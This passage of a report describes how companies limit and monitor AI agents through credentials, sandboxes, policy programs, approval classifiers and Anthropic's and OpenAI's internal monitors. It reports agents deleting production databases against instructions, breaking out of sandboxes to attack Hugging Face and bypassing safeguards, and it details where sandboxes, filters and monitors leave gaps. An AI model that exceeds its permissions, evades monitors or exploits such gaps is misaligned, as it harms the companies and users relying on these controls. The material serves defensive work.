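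Some losses grow over time, such as the computing bill from a hijacked agent. If an agent could spend at most $500 an hour and the company needed eight hours to stop it in the slowest drill, the company could plan for a loss of about $4,000. The World Economic Forum recommends spending caps and rate limits to contain such losses, along with stricter limits on irreversible actions.

The main objection to a cap is that it can rule out useful work because it ignores how unlikely a loss is. An agent that destroyed data only once in a million changes would produce a net gain of $23,200 a week even with no backups, but a $20,000 cap would still rule out the whole job. Safin and Balta warn that an agent with too many constraints has negligible practical benefit. A strict cap on changes to training clusters might also have stopped Claude from repairing Anthropic's clusters.

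How much work a cap would forbid depends on how often agents need to do something irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by customers' agents and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. About 73% of all the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. This suggests that companies could forbid unsupervised irreversible actions without restricting most of an agent's work.

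But Claude judged each action separately, so it could have missed a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps. The judgements also cover customers' agents, not the ones that frontier developers use on their own clusters. A rare action may also be the step that completes a task, as deleting the old column is for the shop.

A cap also depends on knowing what an agent can reach, and OpenAI's agents reached far more than anyone had intended. Even so, a cap works better when the possible loss is unlimited, because a rough list of what an agent can reach is easier to check than a guess about a one-in-a-billion event. Expected value is more useful for ordinary losses. A developer could forbid agents from ever copying model weights, then use expected value to decide whether they may restart failed jobs unsupervised.

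### Widening access later

A company can start a task at a low level of access and raise it as evidence accumulates. For example, ExxonMobil's drilling-data agent could begin by only recommending repairs. Zheng and colleagues suggest giving the agent more freedom as the company gets better at reversing the agent's changes, and less if conditions worsen.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening access for one kind of action at a time and keeping a separate record for each. The record should include proposals that people abandoned, because counting only the changes that went ahead makes the agent look better than it is. The paper cites a practitioner's suggestion that an agent might get more freedom once reviewers approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but warns against relying on a percentage from a small sample.

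The 95% figure is also a poor measure for dangerous actions because it counts every modification equally, whether reviewers corrected a comma or the name of the target database. An agent could pass the 95% test and still destroy data far more often than the break-even rate of 1 in 33,000.

Some limits should stay in place however good an agent's record is. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system in which the riskiest operations need approval from several people. Agents can't start a request for that approval, no matter how reliably they have worked before.

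## Limiting an agent with credentials, permissions and sandboxes

Once a company has chosen an agent's access level, it has to enforce that limit outside the model, with a separate program that blocks forbidden commands whatever the model writes. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions isn't enough. The agents at PocketOS and Replit both broke rules in their instructions.

Dehghantanha argues that engineers should treat a language model as an untrusted code generator, check its output before anything runs, and assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

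OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug. The code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Telling the agent to ignore such instructions might work, but a repository rule that rejects unapproved packages works even if the model is fooled. A credential that lets the agent propose changes but not merge them keeps the bad change out of production. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful.

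Good instructions are still useful, because they make an agent less likely to test its limits. After the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic advised testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). The claim was false in those tests, and Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it saw were real.

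### Identity, credentials and policy

Suppose the online shop's agent has tested the name split on a copy. An engineer has added the two empty columns to the live table, and the agent now sends a command to fill them. The shop can limit what happens next at six points: the agent's identity, its credential, a policy program, the sandbox it runs in, the traffic leaving that sandbox, and the database's own rules.

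A company first needs to know which agent is making a request. OpenAI recommends giving agents identities separate from those of employees, and logging each action with the agent, its task and the person who requested it. With a separate identity, an agent doesn't inherit all of an engineer's permissions, and the company can revoke its access without locking out the engineer. METR saw only one of four frontier developers give agents separate credentials in early 2026.

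The main drawback of giving each agent its own account is the administrative work. Somebody has to create each account and respond when the agent lacks a permission that the engineer has. Two shortcuts remove most of the benefit. If the engineer copies their own permissions to the agent's account, the agent can do as much damage as before. If all the shop's agents share one account, nobody can tell from the logs which agent acted.

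The agent also needs a credential for this task. In OpenAI's design, the company's systems issue a task token that records what the agent may do and for whom. To open the database, the harness must exchange this token for a narrower credential that works on one system, for one kind of action and for a short time, perhaps 30 minutes. A separate service, called a credential broker, keeps the long-lived keys, so the model never sees them and can't reveal them.

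A short lifetime protects against stolen and forgotten credentials better than it protects against misuse by the agent itself. At one command a second, an agent can send 1,800 commands in 30 minutes. If the broker automatically renews the credential during a task, an agent on a day-long task effectively has a credential for the whole day. Without renewal, long jobs stop before they finish. The broker is also a single point of failure, since no agent can get a new credential while it is down.

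Companies can also be careless about withdrawing access. Someone responding to an incident has to both stop the agent and revoke its credentials. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent may leave a valid token with another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

A policy program then checks the command against written rules and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The shop's rules might allow changes to the two new columns, refer any deletion and block exports of the customer list.

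A policy program can enforce distinctions that a credential can't express. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A spending cap would allow the payment, while a rule that refers new contracts to a person would stop it.

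Most policy programs judge each request separately, so they can miss harmful combinations. For example, an agent that is allowed to read customer records and email suppliers can leak the records by doing one after the other, even though each action is acceptable by itself. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a policy program that records what the agent has done during the session, so it can forbid outside messages once the agent has read something confidential. The program also tracks the chain of people and agents who delegated the task, and gives the last agent only the permissions that everyone in the chain has. The World Economic Forum's playbook takes a similar approach.

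Besides allowing or blocking a command, Tallam's program can pause the agent, refer the decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the details of the command, defer it until some condition holds, or undo an action that has already happened. In tests of the core software, each decision took a few millionths of a second, so checking the rules adds almost no delay, but waiting for a person still slows the agent down. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with live agents, so nobody knows how much ordinary work it would block.

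The most serious misconfiguration is a route around the policy program. If the program checks only the agent's database tool, an agent that can run any command on its machine may connect to the database another way. An update may also let a read-only connector write data, so OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them. The shop must decide what happens when the policy program crashes. Tallam's design refuses every action it can't check, which is safer but means a crash stops all the agents.

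### Kinds of sandbox

The three main ways to build a sandbox differ mostly in how much of the underlying computer the agent shares with other programs, especially whether it shares the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to files, memory and the network.

| Kind of sandbox | How it separates the agent | How the agent might still get out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
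| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel refuses files and connections that the rules don't allow | A flaw in the kernel, or a gap in the rules | Little to set up, but some tools fail when they need a forbidden file |
| Container | The agent has its own view of files, programs and the network, but shares the kernel | A flaw in the kernel, or a folder or connection that engineers shared carelessly | Engineers must build and maintain an environment with every tool the agent needs |
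| Virtual machine | The agent has a simulated computer with its own kernel | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine, or a careless connection | More memory, slower starts and extra work to move files in and out |

A virtual machine offers the strongest separation of the three, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. But strong separation doesn't matter if engineers leave a way around it. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server that their sandboxes shared.

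An agent can also use a shared folder to affect what happens outside its sandbox. If it can write to the project's code, it can change what that code does when somebody later runs it outside the sandbox. Claude Code loads its settings from files, and Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session that can edit those files could plant commands that run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code.

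Anthropic introduced sandboxing in Claude Code partly because people were approving too many requests. By default, Claude Code asks before it changes a file or runs most commands, and users who constantly click "approve" may stop reading what they approve. With the sandbox on, Claude can work inside a chosen folder and contact approved servers without asking. It notifies the user only when it tries to go beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use.

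An engineer who used to see 100 requests a day would see 16, and could read each one more carefully. But the figure only measures interruptions, and Anthropic published no matching figure for accidents or escapes. The sandbox makes the agent more convenient, but how much safer it makes the work depends on what engineers allow inside it.

The design restricts both files and network connections, because either restriction is weak without the other. An agent with free network access could send out private keys it finds in the user's files, and one with free file access could change the system's settings to give itself a network connection. The restrictions also apply to any program the agent starts, so it can't escape them by writing and running a script.

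Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers commands that Claude runs in a terminal, but not Claude Code's file-editing tools, the outside tool servers it connects to, or hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Anthropic says the sandbox is therefore not enough by itself for fully unattended work. For that, engineers should run the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox package that Anthropic provides. This matters most when Claude is set to act without asking, because the sandbox is then the main protection left.

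Small configuration details can open other gaps. On Linux, Anthropic's separate package chooses which sensitive files to protect when it starts, so it doesn't protect the same kinds of file in a repository the agent creates later. An optional Linux component blocks local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate, but according to Anthropic's setup guide, it may be missing even when the sandbox runs. Without it, the agent might be able to get a more powerful program outside the sandbox to act for it. Access to Docker, which manages containers and often has administrator rights, would be particularly dangerous.

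A company can also have a good sandbox that its staff don't use. Claude Code doesn't require a container, so adding a standard container to a project only makes it easier for developers to use one. To make them use it, the company has to control which software can run on employees' computers.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A sandbox does little to protect a system if the sandbox contains a key to that system. An agent that finds the key can use it through any connection the sandbox allows, and if the key leaks, someone else can use it from anywhere until the company revokes it.

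The online version of Claude Code avoids this when the agent sends code to GitHub, a service that stores code repositories. The real GitHub token stays with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on the agent's requests. Inside the sandbox, the agent has only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy checks the credential, the repository and the branch (the separate line of changes the agent may work on). If all three are correct, it attaches the real token and forwards the request.

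An attacker who took over this sandbox could still push bad code to the permitted branch, but couldn't copy the token, use it on another repository or reuse it the next day. A similar proxy in front of Railway could have blocked the agent's request to delete PocketOS's production database.

This arrangement makes the agent less flexible, because someone has to build a proxy for each service and the agent can use only the features that the proxy supports. Attackers also have a reason to target the proxy, since it holds real credentials and accepts requests from an untrusted machine. Dehghantanha counts the sandbox and the store of secrets among the components whose failure undermines everything else, and cites a study that found 19 flaws, across 11 agent frameworks, that let attackers run their own code. Adding a protective program is therefore worthwhile only if it is simpler and easier to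 secure than the agent it restrains.

### Controlling outbound traffic

The shop's agent needs to contact only the database and the model, so outbound traffic control can block every other address by default. This stops the agent from sending customers' names to a stranger's website, downloading malicious software or attacking another company.

Limiting an agent to a list of approved network addresses stops it from looking up documentation or installing a missing package unless the sites it needs are on the list. Someone has to ask the list's maintainer to add each new address, and engineers under pressure may approve a whole domain when the agent needs one page. If outsiders can post or store files on a permitted site, an agent can leak data to it. Anthropic's documentation warns that any sandbox with outbound access can leak whatever the agent can read. It adds that a sandbox doesn't change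 what is sent to the model, so the files Claude reads still go to the company that runs it.

Some limits restrict how much data can leave instead of where it can go. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments, because its model weights take up several terabytes. If the weights were two terabytes and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying them out would take about 2.3 days, which would give the security team time to notice. The limit would not protect small secrets, since a 50-megabyte customer list would leave in five seconds and a password almost instantly.

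Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved parts of its network, even if the credential is valid. This stops a thief from using a stolen key outside those parts of the network, but it protects less against the company's own agents, because an agent already working inside them passes the check.

### Rules in the target system

The last limit is in the database, where PostgreSQL can let a login read one column and change another. The shop could let the agent read each customer's number and old name, and write only to the two new columns. The database would then block the agent from deleting the old column even if every earlier check had failed.

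OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. In the shop's case, every route to the customer table ends at the database, including routes that the policy program doesn't check. But a control there keeps the agent from finishing the job. Adding and deleting columns requires ownership of the table, so an engineer has to do both.

The most tempting mistake is to give the agent the owner's login because its login with narrower permissions keeps producing errors. The earlier layers then have to catch everything. Even with the narrower permissions, the agent could write the wrong name in every row of the new columns.

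Du and colleagues apply the same approach to scientific instruments at the Advanced Photon Source. They advise engineers not to rely on the agent to respect physical safety limits. If the instrument's control software doesn't enforce a limit, the agent's tool must. Tools should reject commands to a busy instrument and cap the rate of commands, and an operator must be able to take over immediately.

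Du and colleagues also prefer tools that do a whole job. An agent that needs an image should have a tool for taking one at a given location, without separate control of the motors, shutter and detector. The tool's developers can then build in a safe order of steps. An agent restricted in this way can't do anything the developers didn't foresee, so Du and colleagues allow direct control of devices as a deliberate exception for setup and diagnosis. Instruments are most likely to behave unexpectedly at those times, so the exception needs tighter supervision than routine work.

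### Keeping dangerous powers apart

Limits on single actions don't stop an agent from combining powers that are dangerous together. Nobody can yet reliably stop prompt injection, so Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, for now, an agent have at most two of three powers in one session: reading untrustworthy input, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously. A person should approve its actions, or the company should check them in another reliable way.

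Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant that reads its user's email. A spam message contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The company could prevent the theft in three ways, each of which makes the assistant less useful. It could let the assistant read only email from trusted senders, so the instructions never reach it. It could run the assistant without access to real messages, so there is nothing to steal. Or it could require the user to check each message before it is sent.

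Meta's most relevant example for production systems is a coding agent that quickly changes a company's internal infrastructure. The agent has to reach sensitive systems and change them, so Meta restricts what it reads. A filter checks who wrote each piece of data and blocks anything from an untrusted author, and people can review material it wrongly excluded.

This would work well for an agent that writes code from internal documents. It is harder for an agent that repairs live systems, because the evidence it needs is often in logs, bug reports and customer records, all of which can contain text from outsiders. Filtering them could remove the line that explains the fault.

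An agent's permissions can also change during a session. Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access but no access to internal systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it gains internal access. Its context may still contain a planted instruction, but it can no longer send out what it finds. Starting a new session clears the context, but if the agent saved notes in the first session and reads them in the second, the notes can contain a planted instruction.

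Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. The PocketOS and Replit deletions both happened without a planted instruction. An agent that reads only trusted text follows the rule and can still delete a production database. The rule also treats adding a comment to a file the same as deleting a table, because both change something. It is a quick test of exposure to prompt injection, but companies still need to limit each power separately.

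### Backups, staged release and rollback

Some bad changes will get through, so a company also has to limit how long the damage lasts. The shop's most important protection is a backup that the agent's credential can't access. The shop could keep its backups in a separate account with a different login, and let the live system add new copies but not change or delete old ones. A retention lock also prevents anyone, including an administrator, from deleting a copy before a set date.

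Common backup weaknesses include storing the backups with the data, as at PocketOS, and leaving the backup login where the agent can find it. Another is never testing a restore, so staff discover a missing file or an unreadable copy during an emergency.

The shop also has to keep backups long enough to have a copy from before a fault began. If it keeps seven days of copies and notices a fault on the tenth day, every copy contains the fault. Keeping backups longer takes more storage and creates more copies of customers' personal data, which the shop also has to protect from leaks. Making backups more often reduces how many new orders a deletion could destroy, from up to a day's worth with nightly backups to up to an hour's worth with hourly ones.

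Staged release limits how many people a bad change affects before anyone notices. If the shop has 200,000 customers, it could let the agent fill in the names of 2,000 and check the results before letting it continue. A release program or an engineer should control the move to the next stage, because an agent that can widen its own release could skip the check.

The first stage won't reveal every fault. Suppose the agent splits one name in 500 wrongly. About four of the first 2,000 names will be wrong, and an engineer who checks 100 of them at random has about an 80% chance of missing all four. A program could check that no letters are missing from any name, but not that the split is in the right place. Smaller and slower stages catch more faults, but they take longer. If each of four stages lasts a day, a change the agent could finish in minutes takes four days.

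Rollback returns a system to an earlier version. It works well for code, because the company can reinstall what was running before. Data is harder to roll back because it keeps changing. The shop could keep the old name column for a month after the split and switch the website back to it if something went wrong. But a customer who had changed their name during that month would see their old name, unless the website had been updating the old column too. Rollback also can't recall a confirmation email or retrieve data that an agent has leaked.

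The agent shouldn't control the means of undoing its changes either. If it can delete the previous version of a program, the company may have no version to restore. OpenAI recommends that companies define a recovery path for each kind of consequential action. They should also run response drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including one in which a tool has been taken over.

Frontier developers can roll back a training run by resuming from an earlier saved copy of the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in February. Anthropic lost three days of training. The company would lose far more if it found the same fault after the model had spent months writing code and training its successor.

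### What frontier developers have put in place

In a security effort in spring 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, tightened the isolated environments where its workloads run, and required internal services to verify one another's identity before communicating. It also retired old configurations and some shared internal services, which can become routes out of a sandbox.

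The effort missed cybersecurity tests, where Anthropic acknowledged relying largely on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. After July it moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and added a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It asked outside testers to block all connections by default except the one to the model, keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox, and check this setup before every test. Some tests need the internet, and for those Anthropic now decides with the tester whether they can reliably stop a model that goes beyond its assigned targets.

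Anthropic reviewed recent tests run inside its own sandboxes and found no case in which a model had broken out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had made use of misconfigured sandboxes, though without compromising other systems. These findings are more encouraging about the strength of the sandboxes than about Anthropic's ability to configure them correctly every time. One of its remedies is to test its security rules automatically. For example, if two machines should never be able to exchange traffic, a program checks new infrastructure code to confirm that they still can't.

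Anthropic's everyday internal agents have less protection than its tests do. For the most autonomous uses, the company applies either some form of sandboxing or a classifier that can block individual actions. Charnock and colleagues note that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes and that it also uses lists of permitted websites. In April, Anthropic admitted that it had not tested the sandboxes or the classifiers against the kinds of sabotage it was assessing. It thought Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of these safeguards, because the model had bypassed earlier versions of them for harmless purposes.

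Some agents need access to systems that a sandbox would block. Claude, for example, couldn't have repaired Anthropic's training cluster from a sandbox that blocked access to it. But operators can still give an unsandboxed agent a narrow credential and set the cluster's permissions so that the agent can't delete other people's jobs.

The controls around model weights are stricter. Besides limiting data transfer and requiring a second person's approval, Anthropic makes employees with privileged cloud access log in again every hour. As of April, it had designed these controls to protect against most attackers outside governments and against unsophisticated insiders. It did not design them to stop insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A capable agent working on those systems would have much the same opportunities as these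 insiders.

OpenAI requires isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model or another untrusted source, according to Charnock and colleagues. The rule's advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a particular model is trustworthy. But its value depends on how strong the isolation is and what the isolated machines share, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face also started in sandboxes. Google describes policy engines that check each proposed action against rules, then allow it, block it or ask the user to confirm. Public descriptions like these explain how a control works, but not how many of the company's agents are subject to it.

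All these limits make agents slower or less capable, and *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges that they reduce usability and add friction for users. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards tools that their employer supervises less closely. It recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. An engineer at the shop who is told that the agent lacks permission to read one column can then ask for access to it, instead of seeing only "access denied" and perhaps restarting the agent with the owner's login.

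## Approving and monitoring what an agent does

Even with a narrow credential, the online shop's agent can put a wrong name in every row it is allowed to change. So the shop also has to check what the agent does. A person can approve each action before it runs, a program can judge each action and block the dangerous ones, or a monitor can review the agent's work afterwards. The table shows which harms each check can still prevent.

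| Possible harm | Approval before the action | Automated blocking | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the old name column, and there is no good backup | Prevents it if the person notices | Prevents it if the program recognises the danger | Too late to save the data |
| The agent sends the customer list to an outside address | Prevents it if the person notices | Prevents it if the program recognises the danger | Too late for that list, but can stop further leaks |
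| The agent splits names in the wrong place | Unlikely to help, because the command looks correct | Unlikely to help, for the same reason | Can find the errors while the old column still exists |
| The agent weakens a grader at a frontier developer | Prevents it if the person understands the change | Prevents it if the program covers graders | Prevents most of the harm if it happens before a model trains with the grader |

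Review afterwards can't undo an irreversible action. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so even a reviewer checking one minute later could only have reported the loss. But reviewers have more evidence afterwards, because they can see the results and the whole sequence of steps. Later review also doesn't delay the agent, so a company can apply it to far more work.

Some harms take many steps, and a quick review can stop them partway. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents shared working Hugging Face credentials about 19 hours before agents first extracted secrets from the company's servers, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. Someone who had understood the credential sharing within an hour of it happening could have prevented the extraction.

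### Why people approve almost everything

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its requests for approval, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

Most of the commands people review are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people would refuse a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

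Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

Auto mode also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, and another 800 that testers had approved. In these conditions, where the second check was a tired person clicking through requests, using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than auto mode alone.

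The testers had less at stake than an engineer would, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Even so, an engineer would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to match auto mode, and the decline after 50 requests probably affects engineers too.

Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some terminal commands run without asking. Most of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. A company may therefore believe that a person approves every action when its engineers have turned the requests off.

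Paying for weak approval can be worse than having none. In the earlier example of an agent that changes a database without separate backups, reviewers cost $12,000 a week and caught 70% of the destructive changes. If they caught only 13.6%, they would prevent $10,880 of expected loss a week, less than they cost. A careful $30 review should do much better than a quick click, but only if reviewers spend the time they are paid for.

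People do object when the question is easier to judge. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably concern taste or design, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, but it does suggest that people read a plan before answering. The shop could ask an engineer to approve the whole name split at the start, then ask again just before the agent deletes the old column, showing a sample of old and new names. These two requests would make better use of the engineer's attention than fifty requests to run single commands.

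### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automated decision. Suppose an engineer at the shop asks Claude Code to split the names. Claude first reads the project's files, which auto mode always allows because reading can't change anything. Claude then writes a script in the project folder. Auto mode allows this too, since engineers can review the change and restore the earlier version.

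Next, Claude tries to run the script on the database. A classifier, which is a language model, allows or blocks each terminal command, web request, change outside the project folder and launch of another agent. Users can exempt narrow kinds of command from this check, such as running a code formatter, but auto mode ignores exemptions broad enough to let any command through.

The classifier checks what the action would do and whether the user asked for it. Filling the new columns is part of the engineer's request. Deleting the old column might not be, so the classifier should block it unless the engineer has clearly asked for it. More than twenty default rules block actions such as destroying data, sending internal data outside the company, turning off logs, deploying to production and changing jobs that the agent didn't create. Companies can add their own rules and specify which systems they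 trust.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and Anthropic tells it to block when in doubt. If the first stage blocks an action, the second looks at the same information and reasons before it answers. In its first published tests, Anthropic measured false alarms (harmless actions the classifier blocked) and misses (dangerous actions it allowed).

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
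|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real cases in which an agent had gone too far. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

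In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A person who knows what the user meant could more easily judge whether the user had agreed.

A false alarm causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can look for a safer way to do the job. This matters in long sessions because, at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to the user. If no user is present, it stops.

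The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. An agent could explain a bad action persuasively, and a web page could contain planted instructions, so Anthropic leaves both out. A separate program scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. But the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs. If the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

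When one agent starts another, the first agent's instructions look to the second like a user's request. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions before the second agent starts, while it can still compare them with what the real user asked for. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the first agent uses the results.

Evidence from ordinary use also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. The controlled study is stronger evidence because it tested both checks on the same commands.

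Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, whose miss rate on these attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with no approval step.

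Auto mode has prevented at least one potentially expensive accident at Anthropic, where it is the default for employees. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of containers and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. The testers who caught so little in the study were answering a long series of routine requests. An engineer who knows the system and sees only a few important requests a day is much better placed to catch a problem. The automated check can handle the routine actions so that the engineer has time for the important ones.

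OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, its coding agent. In "auto-review" mode, a second model examines actions that need extra permissions before they run, and either blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI later tried auto-review on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Auto-review existed in July, but OpenAI had not applied it to those tests.

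### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

Anthropic's main internal monitoring system reviews agents' work after it is done. In April 2026 it had two monitors, both using Claude Opus 4.6. One read each reply an agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other also read everything that came before the reply, which takes more compute but makes it easier to tell whether an action was reasonable.

In the harnesses that Anthropic's staff used most, the first monitor checked, for most employees, every reply that contained extended reasoning. The second checked a quarter of the agent's actions, plus anything the first had flagged. Each of the second monitor's samples included the earlier steps, and a session with ten actions had about a 94% chance of being sampled at least once. Elsewhere, the first monitor checked about 5% of tool-using replies with reasoning, and the second checked 0.2% of tool-using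 traffic.

The monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic they read. Other programs discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags, mostly to remove common false alarms, and summarised the most worrying cases. Researchers then read roughly 50 sessions a week. When they found something strange, they reported it on the company's internal messaging system, and staff decided how much effort to put into investigating it.

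This process can miss a serious accident even when the monitor works. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the later filters didn't pass them on to a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed those filters to look for signs of more dangerous misalignment. A company that also wants to learn about honest mistakes needs filters that pass them on too.

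In April the system didn't cover most tests or the stage of training in which models practise tasks. Anthropic had a separate system for training and kept records of most tests, which staff could search later. Since the summer, the program in its internal cybersecurity tests has blocked escape attempts. It also reacts to unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has put a similar program into its riskier training tasks. When outside companies test its models without the usual safeguards, Anthropic asks them to monitor the tests continuously and end any run that goes beyond its permitted targets.

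### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident and set time limits for responding to alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several stages of monitoring, starting with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

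The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of identifying worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, which concern a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, which it wasn't when staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June. The two periods can still add up to an hour, long enough for an agent to send thousands of commands. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

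OpenAI requires this monitoring in all tests and task-based training where the model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model that might be able to carry out very dangerous cyberattacks, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Charnock and colleagues explain that because the most capable monitors are expensive, developers often use cheaper ones widely and save the stronger ones for riskier work. This makes the rules for sorting work by risk as important as the monitors.

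### What coverage and catch rates mean

Coverage is the share of agent activity that is monitored. OpenAI once reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues cite this figure alongside the Hugging Face incident, which began in cybersecurity tests where OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running.

Both statements can be true, because high coverage of one kind of work can leave another kind uncovered. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents and on many of its most important training runs. The agents in the cybersecurity tests were trying to break into software and had fewer safeguards, and nobody was reading their reasoning as they worked. A developer should report coverage separately for each kind of work, and say how much of the unmonitored activity involves agents that can do serious damage.

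A monitor can examine only what the records contain, even if it reviews all of them. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because containers had reset or runs had ended early.

OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that extending coverage would have helped, but weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI had used this one to make its monitors better at recognising the same kinds of behaviour.

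A catch rate is the share of harmful behaviour that a monitor flags, and it depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's first monitor caught 72% of a set of artificial reasoning texts. Its second monitor was tested on artificial transcripts in which a model behaved dangerously, and caught all of them. It also caught five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had chosen because the model had been reckless or created a security risk. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the two misses suggest that real misbehaviour can be less obvious than misbehaviour invented for a test.

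Anthropic also tested the filters that come after the second monitor by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's normal traffic. The filters passed four of the five on. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic hasn't extensively evaluated the later stages and sometimes changes the filters without checking whether they still catch as much.

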